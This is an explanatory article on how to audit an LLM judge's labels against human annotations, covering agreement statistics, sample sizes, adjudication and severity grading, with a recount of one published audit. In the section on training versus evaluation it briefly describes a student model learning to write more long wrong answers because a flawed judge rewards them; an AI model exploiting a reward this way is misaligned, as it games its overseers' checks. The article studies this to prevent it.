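# When an LLM judge disagrees with humans: telling whether the errors will bias models trained on its labels

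## What the judge's errors can do to a trained model

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's labels matched human labels on 97.5% of 3,212 annotations, and called severe discrepancies rare. They concluded that developers could rely on the model's labels to train and evaluate a smaller model.

The 97.5% alone isn't enough to tell whether they were right. The remaining 2.5% might be scattered errors that average out in training, or they might all involve one kind of answer, in which case the smaller model learns a bias from them. Finding out requires comparing the judge's labels with human ones, sorting the disagreements, testing whether the errors follow a pattern, working out how they affect training, and measuring the trained model against human labels.

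An LLM judge is a large language model that labels or scores data in place of a person. A developer writes a prompt containing the material and some instructions, and the model returns a verdict, such as "correct", "7 out of 10" or "answer B is better than answer A". Developers use LLM judges mostly because human annotation is slow and expensive. The word "judge" covers two roles, which a checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) calls "evaluator" and "annotator". An evaluator grades text that another model wrote, and an annotator labels text that no model wrote, often to build a dataset.

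A synthetic label is a label written by the judge instead of a person. The student is the model that a developer trains on the judge's labels, scores or rewards. It is often smaller and cheaper than the judge, but it can also be the next version of a large model. The student learns from the judge's labels without access to the correct answers.

### How the labels reach the student

The simplest way for a judge's errors to reach a trained model is through a fixed set of labels. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues collected answers from 36 open models on 15 question sets. They then prompted Nemotron-Super-v1.5, a large open model from Nvidia, to decide whether each answer was correct, given the question and a reference answer. They used about a million of these verdicts to train a student, a 210-million-parameter encoder (a model that reads and classifies text but doesn't write any).

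In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the judge's output. For each item, the student assigns probabilities to "correct" and "incorrect", and the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the judge's label. If the student gives "correct" a probability of 90% and the judge's label is also "correct", the loss is 0.11 and the student changes little. If the judge mislabelled the answer as incorrect, the loss is 2.30, about twenty times larger, and the update moves the student towards the mistake. The label can also be a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had one large model grade answers from 0 to 9 and trained smaller models to predict the grade.

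Preference labels instead record which of two answers to the same prompt the judge thinks is better, and the student learns to rank answers the same way. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes using such labels to train reward models, which score answers by how much people would like them. Its judges followed nearly the same guideline as the human annotators and saw up to eight labelled pairs as examples. Preference labels don't record how good each answer is on its own, so a judge that overrates both answers by the same amount still picks the right winner.

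During reinforcement learning, the judge grades the student's own answers. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), the judge reads the question, the answer and one criterion, then outputs True or False. The answer gets the criterion's weight if the verdict is True and zero otherwise. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds up the weights of the criteria marked True and divides by the total of the positive weights. With three criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, an answer that meets only the first and last should score 0.7. If the judge mistakenly marks the middle criterion True, the answer scores 1.0, the same as an answer that meets all three. The student writes several answers to each question (eight in the second paper's experiments), and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

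Labels made before training contain a fixed set of judge errors. When the judge instead rewards text the student has just written, the errors in those rewards change as the student changes.

### Agreement, and what it hides

The agreement rate is the share of items on which the judge's label equals the human label. It counts every disagreement alike, so with right-or-wrong labels it doesn't distinguish false positives (wrong answers the judge accepts) from false negatives (right answers the judge rejects).

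Take a hundred answers, and suppose for the moment that the human labels are true.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Human: right | 89 | 5 |
| Human: wrong | 5 | 1 |

The judge agreed with the human labels on 90% of the answers, but it accepted five of the six wrong ones. Accepting every answer would have given 94% agreement.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic that dates from 1960, corrects for this. It starts from the observed agreement p_o and subtracts p_e, the agreement two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own totals but handed the labels out at random. Then it divides by the largest value that difference could take:

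κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Both raters accept 94% of the answers and reject 6%, so p_e is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.8872, and kappa is 0.0128 / 0.1128, or about 0.11. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If the same ten disagreements had occurred among answers split evenly between right and wrong, p_e would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.80.

The same effect appears in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary eye specialists who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but kappa was 0.18 because nearly every dog passed. When the researchers rebalanced the table while keeping the 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77. *AI scientists produce results without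 reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports 92.6% agreement among three human experts but a kappa of 0.067, again because most labels were "correct".

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* treats such a low kappa as an artefact of the skew and prefers an adjusted version, which comes out at 0.853. With two labels, the adjusted version is simply twice the agreement rate minus one, so it adds no information. It is more useful to look at the rare class separately. For the dogs' left eyes, Kowalska and colleagues reported 94% agreement on passes and 22% on fails. The matching pair for a judge is the true positive rate (the share of right answers it accepts) and the true negative rate (the share of wrong answers it rejects), which are 95% and 17% in the table above. A developer who plans to use the judge to catch wrong answers needs the 17%, which is not apparent from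 the 90% agreement rate or the kappa of 0.11.

Agreement also depends on which human judgments the judge is compared with and on the grading scale. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a judge that reached 0.83 agreement with at least one expert but only 0.51 with the majority of experts. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 people and six language models scored the same 150 items on three scales, and the models' scores were closest to the people's on the 0–5 scale and furthest from them on the 0–10 scale. An agreement rate may therefore not hold if the judge, the prompt, the scale or the group of people changes.

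### How bad, and whether there is a pattern

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues write of "severe discrepancies that could introduce systemic bias". The phrase combines two questions, how severe a single disagreement is and whether the errors as a group follow a pattern. These questions need different evidence, and the answer to one can be reassuring when the answer to the other is not.

Severity is judged separately for each item. A disagreement is severe if the judge is wrong and the error changes what a model learns from the label or what people conclude from it. It is mild if the human made a mistake, if either answer is reasonable, or if the judge was a point off on a long scale. Telling severe disagreements from mild ones requires adjudication, which means reviewing the disputed item to decide whether the judge, the human or neither was wrong.

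Whether errors are random or systematic is a property of the whole set of errors. They are random if, given the true label, they do not depend on any feature of the item, and systematic if they depend on a feature such as the item's length, format or topic, or which model wrote it. A judge with random errors can still make one kind of error more often than the other. For example, it might wrongly accept 10% of wrong answers and wrongly reject 2% of right ones, and its errors would count as random as long as those rates held across features such as length and topic. Li and colleagues list systematic errors from earlier research: judges tend to favour longer answers and options that come late in a list, and to give unnaturally high scores to text generated by the same model as the judge.

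A teacher marking history essays out of 20 can make errors that are mild or severe, and random or systematic. If she gives a borderline essay 13 when on another day she would have given it 12 or 14, the error is mild and random. If she turns two pages at once, misses the best part of a good essay and fails it, the error is severe but still random, because it could have happened to any essay. If she passes every essay longer than four pages, even those that are off topic, her errors are severe and systematic, and pupils will learn that they can pass by writing more.

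Mild, systematic errors are the easiest to overlook. If a marker gives every typed essay one extra mark, no single pupil has much to complain about, and a second marker who checked a handful of essays would call the differences trivial. But if one school types its essays and another writes them by hand, the comparison between the schools is off by a full mark. Marking ten thousand more essays would average out the marker's slips on borderline essays, but it would not remove this error.

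*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) gives a small real example. A judge scored how specific students' study goals were, from 0 to 2, in ten conversations that human experts had also scored. It was one point too high on seven of them and never too low. Although one point is the smallest possible error on this scale, the errors raised the average score from 1.0 to 1.7 and the share of goals with the top score from 20% to 70%. In one conversation, the judge's written reasoning praised the goal as measurable and actionable when the rubric asked only about specificity, so the error seems to have depended on a feature of the text unrelated to the true label. After several rounds of rewriting the prompt, Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that also handles scores) rose from 0.222 to 0.894.

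Fang and colleagues use "systematic" a little more broadly, for any error that consistently pushes labels in one direction. A judge that adds one point to every item's score makes a systematic error by their definition.

### Training and evaluation are different uses

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a 2025 critique of LLM judges, lists three uses for them, taken from an earlier survey: evaluating performance, improving models through rewards or feedback, and constructing data. For a model trained on a judge's labels, these reduce to training and evaluation. In evaluation, people report the model's accuracy as the share of its answers that the judge accepts. An error can harm training but not evaluation, or the reverse.

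A judge that adds one point to every score mostly causes problems for evaluation. The reported average is a point too high, which matters a great deal if anyone compares it with the average of a system scored by humans. The extra point may have no effect on training. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, takes the rewards for a group of answers, subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so an extra point on every answer cancels exactly. It doesn't cancel at the top of the scale, where scores can't go any higher. In the study-goals example, five of the six goals that deserved a 1 got a 2, the same score as the two best. Rewarding a student with those scores would not teach it to prefer the two best goals to those five.

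A judge's errors on a rare kind of answer can bias training even when they barely change measured accuracy. Suppose a judge accepts any wrong answer over a thousand words, and one in two hundred of the trained model's answers is that long. These errors change measured accuracy by at most half a percentage point. But if the same judge supplies the rewards, every long wrong answer gets full reward, which encourages the model to write more of them. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that less capable judges may accept overly long incorrect answers and so mislead training. The warning appears in a note on the training set-up, without a measurement of how often this happens.

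Random error can also do harm. The lopsided judge from earlier, with its 10% and 2% error rates, would report 62.8% for a student whose true accuracy is 60%, and 89.2% for one at 90%. Both figures are close to the true ones, but the gap between the students shrinks from 30 points to 26.4. A student trained on the same judge's labels might be unharmed, because most of the labels on any kind of answer are still right. Fang and colleagues simulated a similar effect in a regression with a true slope of 0.50. Shifting the predictor up by one point everywhere left the estimated slope at 0.49, while adding random noise cut it to 0.29.

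There is also some direct evidence that more accurate labels do not always train a better model. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that gave True or False on each criterion with judges that gave a 0–10 rating. With the stronger of their two judges, ratings were less accurate in all four settings, yet the students trained on ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. They suggest this is because ratings produce fewer ties, so training has more differences to work with. Most of the gains were small, and several were within one standard deviation of repeated runs. Liu and colleagues found that two types of judge that scored similarly on a fixed agreement test produced very different students. Both studies compared the judges with a stronger model, or a vote among several, rather than with people.

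## Comparing the judge with humans and sorting the disagreements

To find out what kind of errors a judge makes, a developer needs to compare its labels with human labels. Fang and colleagues advise choosing the target agreement rate before anyone sees the results, and basing it on what the labels are for. Otherwise it's tempting to accept whatever rate comes out.

### Drawing the sample

The sample should come from the pool of items that the judge will label for training. In a simple random sample, every item has the same chance of selection, so the severe share in the sample estimates the severe share in the pool without any correction. But the sample will contain few rare items. If the judge rejects 10% of answers, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 100 rejections.

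A stratified sample avoids this problem. The developer splits the pool into groups and draws a set number of items from each. The groups can be based on task, source model or the judge's verdict, since the judge's error rate may differ across them. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, drew such a sample to check a judge that labelled 32,340 chatbot replies, each written after a user had disputed the chatbot's answer. An expert labelled 320 of the replies, spread across models, tasks, subjects and kinds of challenge.

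Results from a stratified sample need reweighting. Suppose the judge accepted 90% of the answers in the pool, and the developer samples 500 accepted and 500 rejected ones. The developer finds 10 severe errors among the acceptances (2%) and 50 among the rejections (10%). The raw error rate is 60 in 1,000, or 6%, but rejections make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the pool. Weighting each group by its share of the pool gives an error rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%.

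Compared with a random sample of 1,000, the equal split raises the standard error of the overall figure from 0.52 to 0.58 percentage points but lowers the standard error for the rejections from about 3 points to 1.3.

A sample can also be less informative than its size suggests when many items share an origin. The 32,340 replies in Alnasser and colleagues' study all derive from 210 base questions, 154 per question. If the judge misreads one question, it may mislabel many of the replies to it. A sample with one or two replies per question is therefore more informative than one of the same size with twenty replies from each of a few questions.

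Fang and colleagues add that the human-labelled sample must not appear in the judge's prompt or in any data used to tune the judge. A judge that has seen the sample's labels will agree with them more often than with human labels on other data.

### How many items to label

Severe errors may be rare, and it takes a large sample to measure a rare event. Suppose about 1% of the judge's labels are severe errors, and the developer wants a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 points either side. The standard formula gives the sample size, where p is the expected share and d is the margin:

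n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² = 3.84 × 0.0099 / 0.0035² ≈ 3,100

A sample that large would contain about 31 severe errors. With 300 items, the developer would expect three, and the exact confidence interval for three cases in 300 is 0.2% to 2.9%. In a pool of a million labels, that is 2,000 to 29,000 severe errors.

The audit may also find no severe errors. If the true share of severe errors is p, the chance that n independent items contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. Finding no severe errors in 100 items therefore rules out a share above 3% with 95% confidence. The bound falls to 1% with 300 items and 0.1% with 3,000. If the audit finds one severe error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 items.

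The bound for the whole sample doesn't apply to each task separately. If 1,000 items are split equally among ten tasks and the judge makes no severe errors, the bound is 0.3% overall but 3% for each task. A judge could make severe errors on one in forty of a task's items and still have about an 8% chance of making none in the 100 sampled.

Most of the work is in the first round of labelling. Two human labels for each of 3,100 items make 6,200 labels, but if the judge disagrees with the humans on 2.5% of the items, only about 78 need further review.

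### How far two humans agree

Each item needs at least two human labels, from people who see neither the judge's label nor each other's. With only one human label per item, the developer can't tell whether a low agreement rate means the judge is poor or the task is hard.

One of the labels in Alnasser and colleagues' study recorded whether the chatbot maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim after the user disputed it. The judge agreed with the expert on 70.9% of the 320 replies (kappa 0.52). A second expert labelled 100 of the same replies blind, and the two experts agreed on 69% (kappa 0.54). Alnasser and colleagues took the similar kappas to suggest that much of the difficulty lay in the fine distinctions between categories and not in the judge.

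The study's own data give reason to doubt that unclear replies caused most of the judge's disagreements. If they had, the judge should have done much better on the replies that both experts put in the same category, which they had evidently found clear. It matched them on only 31 of those 69 replies (44.9%). For the three other kinds of label in the study, it matched the experts' shared answer in 84–96% of cases.

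The two kappas also come from different sets of replies. Even if the judge had matched the first expert on all 31 replies where the experts differed, it would have agreed with that expert on only 62 of the 100, compared with 70.9% of the full 320. The 100 replies were therefore probably harder for it than the rest.

The judge did far better when Alnasser and colleagues merged the four categories into two, claims kept (maintained or modified) and claims dropped (abandoned or replaced). It then matched the experts' shared answer 85.2% of the time. So its labels look usable for counting how often chatbots drop a claim, but much less so for counting how often they soften one.

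Human disagreement still limits how closely a developer can expect a judge to match people, but a judge can agree with a person more often than two people agree with each other. If two people each answer a yes/no question correctly 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, when both are right or both are wrong. A judge that makes independent errors at the same rate will also agree with each of them 82% of the time, while a perfect judge will agree 90% of the time. To agree more often than that, a judge would have to repeat some of the person's mistakes.

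A judge can agree with a human more closely than another human does. In Alnasser and colleagues' study, kappa for the label of who holds authority in the reply was 0.78 between the judge and one expert but only 0.56 between the two experts. The judge may have been more accurate than the second expert, or it may have read the instructions the way the first expert did, and we can't tell which from the kappas.

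### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison into a yes/no decision. A judge passes if its labels are about as good a match for a group of annotators as one more human's labels would be. The test needs at least three human annotators and, in most of their cases, 50 to 100 items. It works like this:

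1. Leave out one of the annotators, say Ana. On each item, work out what share of the other annotators gave the same label as Ana, and what share gave the same label as the judge.
2. Count the share of items on which the judge matched the others at least as well as Ana did. Then count the share on which Ana matched them at least as well as the judge did. Ties count towards both shares.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's share is larger than Ana's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of the judge's labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the humans were experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
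4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

When ε is 0.2, the allowance is generous enough that a judge can pass the test while losing to every annotator three times as often as it wins. Suppose the judge and Ana tie on 80 of 100 items, the judge does better on 5, and Ana does better on 15. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 85% and Ana's is 95%. The gap of 10 points is small enough to pass, and the judge would pass the whole test if the other annotators gave the same result.

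Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on ten datasets. On nine of these, at least one model passed with at least one style of prompt. But a single pass or fail for a whole dataset can hide large differences within it. When the models scored images of skin lesions, all of them passed on colour features but struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetric.

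The test requires the same few people to label a shared set of items, which many projects can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same authors, removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label and measures how much agreement falls. It repeats this over many random resamplings of the items. The judge passes if disagreement very probably rises by no more than a tenth. For example, if the humans' Krippendorff's alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by up to 0.04.

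Omar and colleagues ran this test on 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings of judge and dataset (35.3%) with step-by-step reasoning prompts, and in 95 (47.3%) with the best prompt for each judge. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

One of the datasets came with reference labels, so the test's verdicts could be checked against them. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average human annotator, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test picks out judges that are accurate overall, although it comes from a single dataset of small photographs.

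A pass doesn't show that the judge's errors are harmless. Omar and colleagues note that the test can't detect errors the judge shares with the human annotators. The test also becomes meaningless when the humans barely agree. In their simulations, a judge that labelled at random started to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. For the original test, Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately pick weak annotators to make a judge look good.

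Both tests average over items, which is their biggest limitation for anyone who plans to train on the labels. For example, the judge described earlier accepts any wrong answer over a thousand words. If such answers make up 4% of a 100-item sample and the judge ties with the humans on everything else, it loses to each annotator on only those items and would comfortably pass the original test, even with the strictest allowance of 0.1.

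Omar and colleagues found a case where averaging hid a problem. Four models passed the test on a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. When the researchers reran the test separately for each of 13 demographic groups of annotators, three of the four failed for the Latinx annotators, and only Gemma-3-12B passed for every group.

### Adjudicating the disagreements

After the humans and the judge have labelled the sample, someone who supplied none of the labels should review the items on which they differ. Where an exact check exists, such as running the code, it is better than a human reviewer. It helps if the reviewer labels each item first and then sees the competing labels in random order and without names. The judge's written reasoning should stay hidden at this stage, because its style would reveal which label is the judge's, and a fluent justification can be persuasive even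 when it is wrong.

The adjudicator should also receive some items on which everyone agreed, mixed in with the disputed ones. Otherwise the audit cannot catch mistakes that the judge and the humans share. If the adjudicator finds no mistakes in 100 randomly chosen agreed items, the rule from earlier gives an upper bound of about 3% on their share of agreed items.

For each disagreement the adjudicator records a cause. Suppose the task is to mark short history answers as correct or incorrect against a reference answer:

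- **Human slip.** A person misread 1789 as 1798 and marked a right answer wrong.
- **Ambiguous item.** The question asks when the French Revolution ended. The reference says 1799, but the answer gives 1794, with the fall of Robespierre, and a historian could defend either.
- **Unclear instruction.** The answer gives the right date and then adds a false detail, and the guidelines don't say whether that counts as correct.
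- **Judge error.** The judge accepted 1879 where the reference says 1789.

It is often hard to tell an ambiguous item from an unclear instruction. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) asked 33 graduate students to label 720 pairs of chatbot replies. In one task the students rated each reply from 1 to 5, and in the other they chose the better reply and said by how much. Two students labelled each pair, and the same students did both tasks. Their labels were three or more points apart on 9.8% of the ratings and 13% of the comparisons. These badly disputed items overlapped little between the two tasks, with a score of 0.25, where 1 would mean the same items were disputed in both.

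So an item may look ambiguous only because of how the question was asked. Before treating it as ambiguous, the adjudicator can check whether a clearer instruction would settle it. The low overlap may be partly due to chance, though. With only two labels per item, one careless rating can create a large gap that may not recur in the second task.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that dropping the badly disputed items raised kappa for the ratings from 0.48 to 0.70. Some increase was inevitable, since they removed the largest disagreements. Cleaning training data this way may be reasonable, but a developer shouldn't do it to an audit sample, because many of the judge's errors will be among the disputed items.

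If many of the disagreements come from unclear instructions, the developer should rewrite the instructions and repeat the audit on new items. The old items shaped the new wording, so the agreement rate on them will probably be too high.

### Grading severity on ordered scales

Some judge errors confirmed by adjudication matter more than others. On an ordered scale, such as a score from 1 to 5, the simplest guide is how far the judge was from the right score. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call an error of one step "boundary ambiguity", because the judge has confused two neighbouring levels, and an error of two or more steps "conceptual misidentification", which often means the judge has misunderstood what the scale measures.

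They also try to estimate how much of each type of error comes from the difficulty of the task and how much from the model. People who had no part in making the reference labels label a small sample, using the same instructions as the model. Let m be the share of items on which the model makes a given type of error, and h the share on which these people do. Then

task-driven error = h × m / (h + m)

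model-specific error = m − h × m / (h + m) = m² / (h + m)

The calculation is done separately for one-step errors and larger ones. If people are one step off on 10% of items and the model is one step off on 30%, the task-driven part of the model's 30% is 7.5 percentage points and the model-specific part is 22.5.

Xu and colleagues applied this to GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 on four education datasets. Two graduate students supplied the human labels.

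| Task | Levels | Agreement between the two students (alpha) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom: sort learning objectives by the kind of thinking they need | 6 | 0.87 | Models did well without examples |
| MathDial: classify a tutor's teaching moves | 4 | 0.71 | Students' errors were mostly of two or more steps; better prompts helped little |
| Uptake: rate how far a teacher builds on what a student said | 3 | 0.63 | Students' errors were often one step; tuning the prompt on 200 labelled examples helped a lot |
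| GUG: rate the grammar of language learners' sentences | 4 | 0.60 | Models did relatively poorly |

The models tended to do worse on tasks where the students made more errors of two or more steps, while the students' overall accuracy and agreement did not consistently predict the models' accuracy. This fits the idea that large errors signal a deeper problem than small ones, but four tasks are too few to establish it.

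GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks. Nearly all of the improvement came from reducing model-specific error, while task-driven error differed by less than one percentage point on each task. Better prompts had the same effect. Xu and colleagues concluded that better models and prompts fix model-specific errors but not task-driven ones, and that the task-driven error of a simple prompt predicts how much prompting can help.

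The formula produces much of this result. Suppose people make a certain type of error on 10% of items (h), while one model makes it on 40% (m) and a better model on 30%. The task-driven part falls from 8 points to 7.5, and the model-specific part from 32 to 22.5. Nearly all of the improvement counts as model-specific, whatever its real cause. This happens because the task-driven part can never exceed h and changes little when m is much larger than h.

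The split is also unreliable when humans and the model err equally often. If both are wrong on 20% of items, the formula assigns 10 points to the task and 10 to the model. It does this whether they made the same mistakes on the same items, which would suggest that the task caused them, or erred on entirely different items. The human error rates are also rough, because the main results use 20 items per task, so one item changes a student's error rate by 5 points.

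A developer who has human and judge labels for the same items can check whether the judge and the humans had trouble with the same ones. If the judge's errors fall mainly on items where the humans also disagreed or went wrong, the task is probably the main cause. If many fall on items that the humans found easy, as they did with the four-way labels in Alnasser and colleagues' study, the main cause is probably the judge.

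Xu and colleagues call error that comes from the task "systematic" and error that comes from the model "random". By their definitions, a judge's habit of overrating long answers would count as random error, though it would usually be called systematic.

The distance between the judge's rating and the human's is still a useful first guide to how serious an error is, but the cut-off has to suit the scale. A two-point gap covers the whole of a three-point scale but may be a matter of taste on a ten-point one. Dsouza and Kovatchev collected ratings on a five-point scale and found that the two people were exactly two points apart 18% of the time. They treated those items as unambiguous, but Xu and colleagues' rule would class a two-point error as serious.

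Small errors can also be severe if they move a score across a cutoff. If a developer trains only on answers that score 7 or more out of 10, a 6 that the judge marks as 7 adds an answer that should have been left out, while a 2 marked as 4 doesn't change the training set. The tests for patterns cover one-step errors that all point the same way, like those in the study-goal scores.

### Grading severity on yes/no labels

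With yes/no labels, every error is one step, so distance can't separate severe errors from mild ones. The adjudicator has to grade severity by the error's cause, direction and consequence.

The cause comes from adjudication, and only a judge error can be severe.

An error's direction is whether it is a false positive or a false negative, and which is worse depends on how the judge is used. If the judge screens chatbot replies for dangerous advice, letting a dangerous reply through is usually worse than blocking a safe one. If it picks out correct solutions to very hard problems, there may be only a handful of them, so rejecting one could be worse than accepting a wrong solution.

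The consequence is what would happen if a student learned from the label or a developer relied on it. Suppose the judge accepts two wrong answers to medical questions. One misspells a drug's name, although the guidelines require exact spelling, and the other gives ten times the right dose. Both are false positives, but a student that learned to give answers like the second could hurt someone.

Wrongly rejecting answers can also bias the student model. If the judge marks "1/2" wrong because the reference says "0.5", one such label does little damage, but a student trained on thousands of them might learn that fractions are wrong.

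Grading the errors takes judgement, so the developer should write down the rules before the review starts. A second person should grade at least some of the errors without seeing the first person's grades. If the two can't agree on which errors are severe, the estimated share of severe errors will depend on who did the grading.

| What the adjudicator finds | How to count it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
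| Human slip | Not a judge error | Correct the human label and keep the item in the sample |
| Ambiguous item | Mild | Accept either label and report the share of such items |
| Unclear instruction | Not yet gradable | Rewrite the instruction and audit new items |
| Judge error, ordered scale, one step, no important line crossed | Mild | Record whether the judge was too high or too low |
| Judge error, ordered scale, beyond the agreed cut-off or across an important line | Severe | Count it towards the severe share |
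| Judge error, yes/no label, little or no consequence | Mild | Record the direction |
| Judge error, yes/no label, would teach something false or change a reported result | Severe | Count it towards the severe share |
| Judge and humans agree, but all are wrong | Grade it like any other judge error | Estimate how common it is from the sample of agreed items |

The severe share is the number of severe cases divided by the size of the whole sample, not by the number of disagreements. If the sample is stratified, the calculation needs the sampling weights. For example, if 3,100 randomly drawn items produce 78 disagreements and 12 of those are severe, the severe share is 0.4%, plus whatever the check of agreed items adds. Dividing 12 by 78 gives 15%, which is the share of disagreements that are severe. Published audits use both denominators, so their severe shares can be compared only after checking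 which one each audit used.

The audit file should also record the length, format, task and source model of every item, including those on which everyone agreed. Without the agreed items, a developer who finds that half of the severe errors involve long answers can't tell whether the judge does worse on long answers or whether half of all the answers were long.

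## How large the severe share has been found to be

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues claim that severe discrepancies are rare, based on 80 disagreements that they sorted by cause. They published enough detail for anyone to repeat the count.

### Recounting the 80 disagreements

Eleven annotators labelled a random sample of the answers, giving 3,212 labels to compare with the judge's. Agreement ranged from 96.3% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat popular misconceptions, to 99.4% on the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition. The 80 disagreements had these causes:

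| Cause | Share of the 80 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | 33% | The answer was ambiguous, and a reasonable person could have marked it either way |
| Verbose answer | 22% | A long answer with several valid steps or partial answers confused the judge |
| Human reading error | 19% | The person misread the answer |
| Judge reading error | 17% | The judge misread the answer, for no obvious reason in the text |
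| Semantic closeness | 9% | The answer and the reference differed only subtly in meaning |

The researchers report that severe discrepancies make up less than half of the disagreements and under 1.25% of the data, but they don't list the causes they counted as severe. Human slips and ambiguous answers aren't judge errors, which leaves verbose answers, judge reading errors and semantic closeness. The first two account for 39% of the disagreements, or about 31 labels, which is 0.97% of the sample (95% confidence interval about 0.7% to 1.4%). Adding semantic closeness raises the total to 48%, or about 38 labels and 1.2% of the sample (0.9% to 1.6%). This larger total is just under both reported limits, so it is probably the one the researchers used.

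The researchers don't describe who decided which answers were ambiguous, or whether that person knew which label came from the judge. But even if every "interpretation" case were really a judge error, the severe share would be only about 2%.

The training labels came from seven of the 15 question sets. Average agreement was 97.3% on those seven and 97.6% on the other eight, so the sample seems representative of the training data. A severe share of 0.97% to 1.2% means roughly 10,000 to 12,000 severe errors in a million labels.

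People misread answers about as often as the judge did, so replacing the judge with one person per answer would have left about as many misreadings in the training data. Of the 80 disagreements, those over verbose answers are the most likely to be systematic errors, because only the judge had trouble with these answers and the trouble came from a feature of the text.

### What the 80 disagreements can't settle

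The researchers don't report how often two people agreed with each other, but the causes of the disagreements allow a rough guess. Human misreadings affected about 0.5% of the labels, and ambiguous answers affected about 0.8%. If two people misread independently and split on ambiguous answers as often as a person and the judge did, they would disagree on a little under 2% of answers. The judge and the humans disagreed on 2.5%, so the judge may agree with a person nearly as often as a second person would.

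It's also unclear how many different answers the annotators saw. The main text refers to 3,212 "annotations" and the appendix to 3,212 "annotated samples". If several people labelled the same answer, there were fewer than 3,212 answers, and the confidence intervals above are too narrow.

The researchers also don't report checking the labels on which the judge and the humans agreed. If the annotators relied on the benchmark's reference answers, as the judge did, a wrong reference would have misled both. If 1% of these 3,132 labels were wrong, that would add 31 errors and double the lower count.

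A bigger gap is the direction of the errors. By the judge's labels, only 19.8% of the models' answers were right on the 2024 AIME questions and 14.4% on the 2025 ones. High agreement is easier to reach when most answers are wrong. The researchers also tested BLEURT, an older automatic scoring model, which matched the judge's labels 80.0% of the time on AIME 2024 but only 23.8% of the time on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Those figures are almost exactly the shares of wrong answers on the two sets, so BLEURT was evidently marking nearly every answer wrong.

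The judge did far better than that, agreeing with the humans on 98.7% of the AIME 2024 labels, which would give a kappa of about 0.96. But if all its errors there were rejections of right answers, it would have rejected about 6% of the right answers, and about 4% on AIME 2025. The worst case is larger on ARC-Easy, where the judge accepted 84.9% of the answers and agreed with the humans on 96.9%. If all the disagreements were wrong answers that it accepted, it would have accepted about 17% of the wrong answers. These are upper limits, and the real rates are probably much lower, since some of the disagreements were human slips or ambiguous answers. A published table of false positives and false negatives for each question set would have made these estimates unnecessary.

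If the sample was spread evenly across the 36 models that wrote the answers, it contained about 89 answers and about two disagreements per model, which is too few to tell whether the judge treats some models worse than others. If the 18 or so errors on verbose answers all came from three wordy models, the judge would have mislabelled about 7% of those models' answers.

The models differ in how wordy they are, which gives some reason to suspect clustering. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues scored answers by matching text instead of using a judge, models in Google's Gemma-3 family lost 12 to 31 points on questions about a passage, often because their answers were too long to match the reference.

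Even if every severe error went the same way, overall accuracy would shift by only about one percentage point, but the shift could be much larger for a single model, question set or type of answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues concluded that the judge's labels "faithfully" reflect true performance, and they gave a formula for correcting measured accuracy, which assumes that the student matches the judge equally often whether the judge is right or wrong. Their audit supports the conclusion for the overall average, but it would need to show where the errors occur to support it for comparisons between models.

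### Audits where most disagreements were mild

Checking whether an answer matches a reference is one of the easier tasks for an LLM judge. Agreement with humans is often much lower on other tasks, although many of the extra disagreements are mild.

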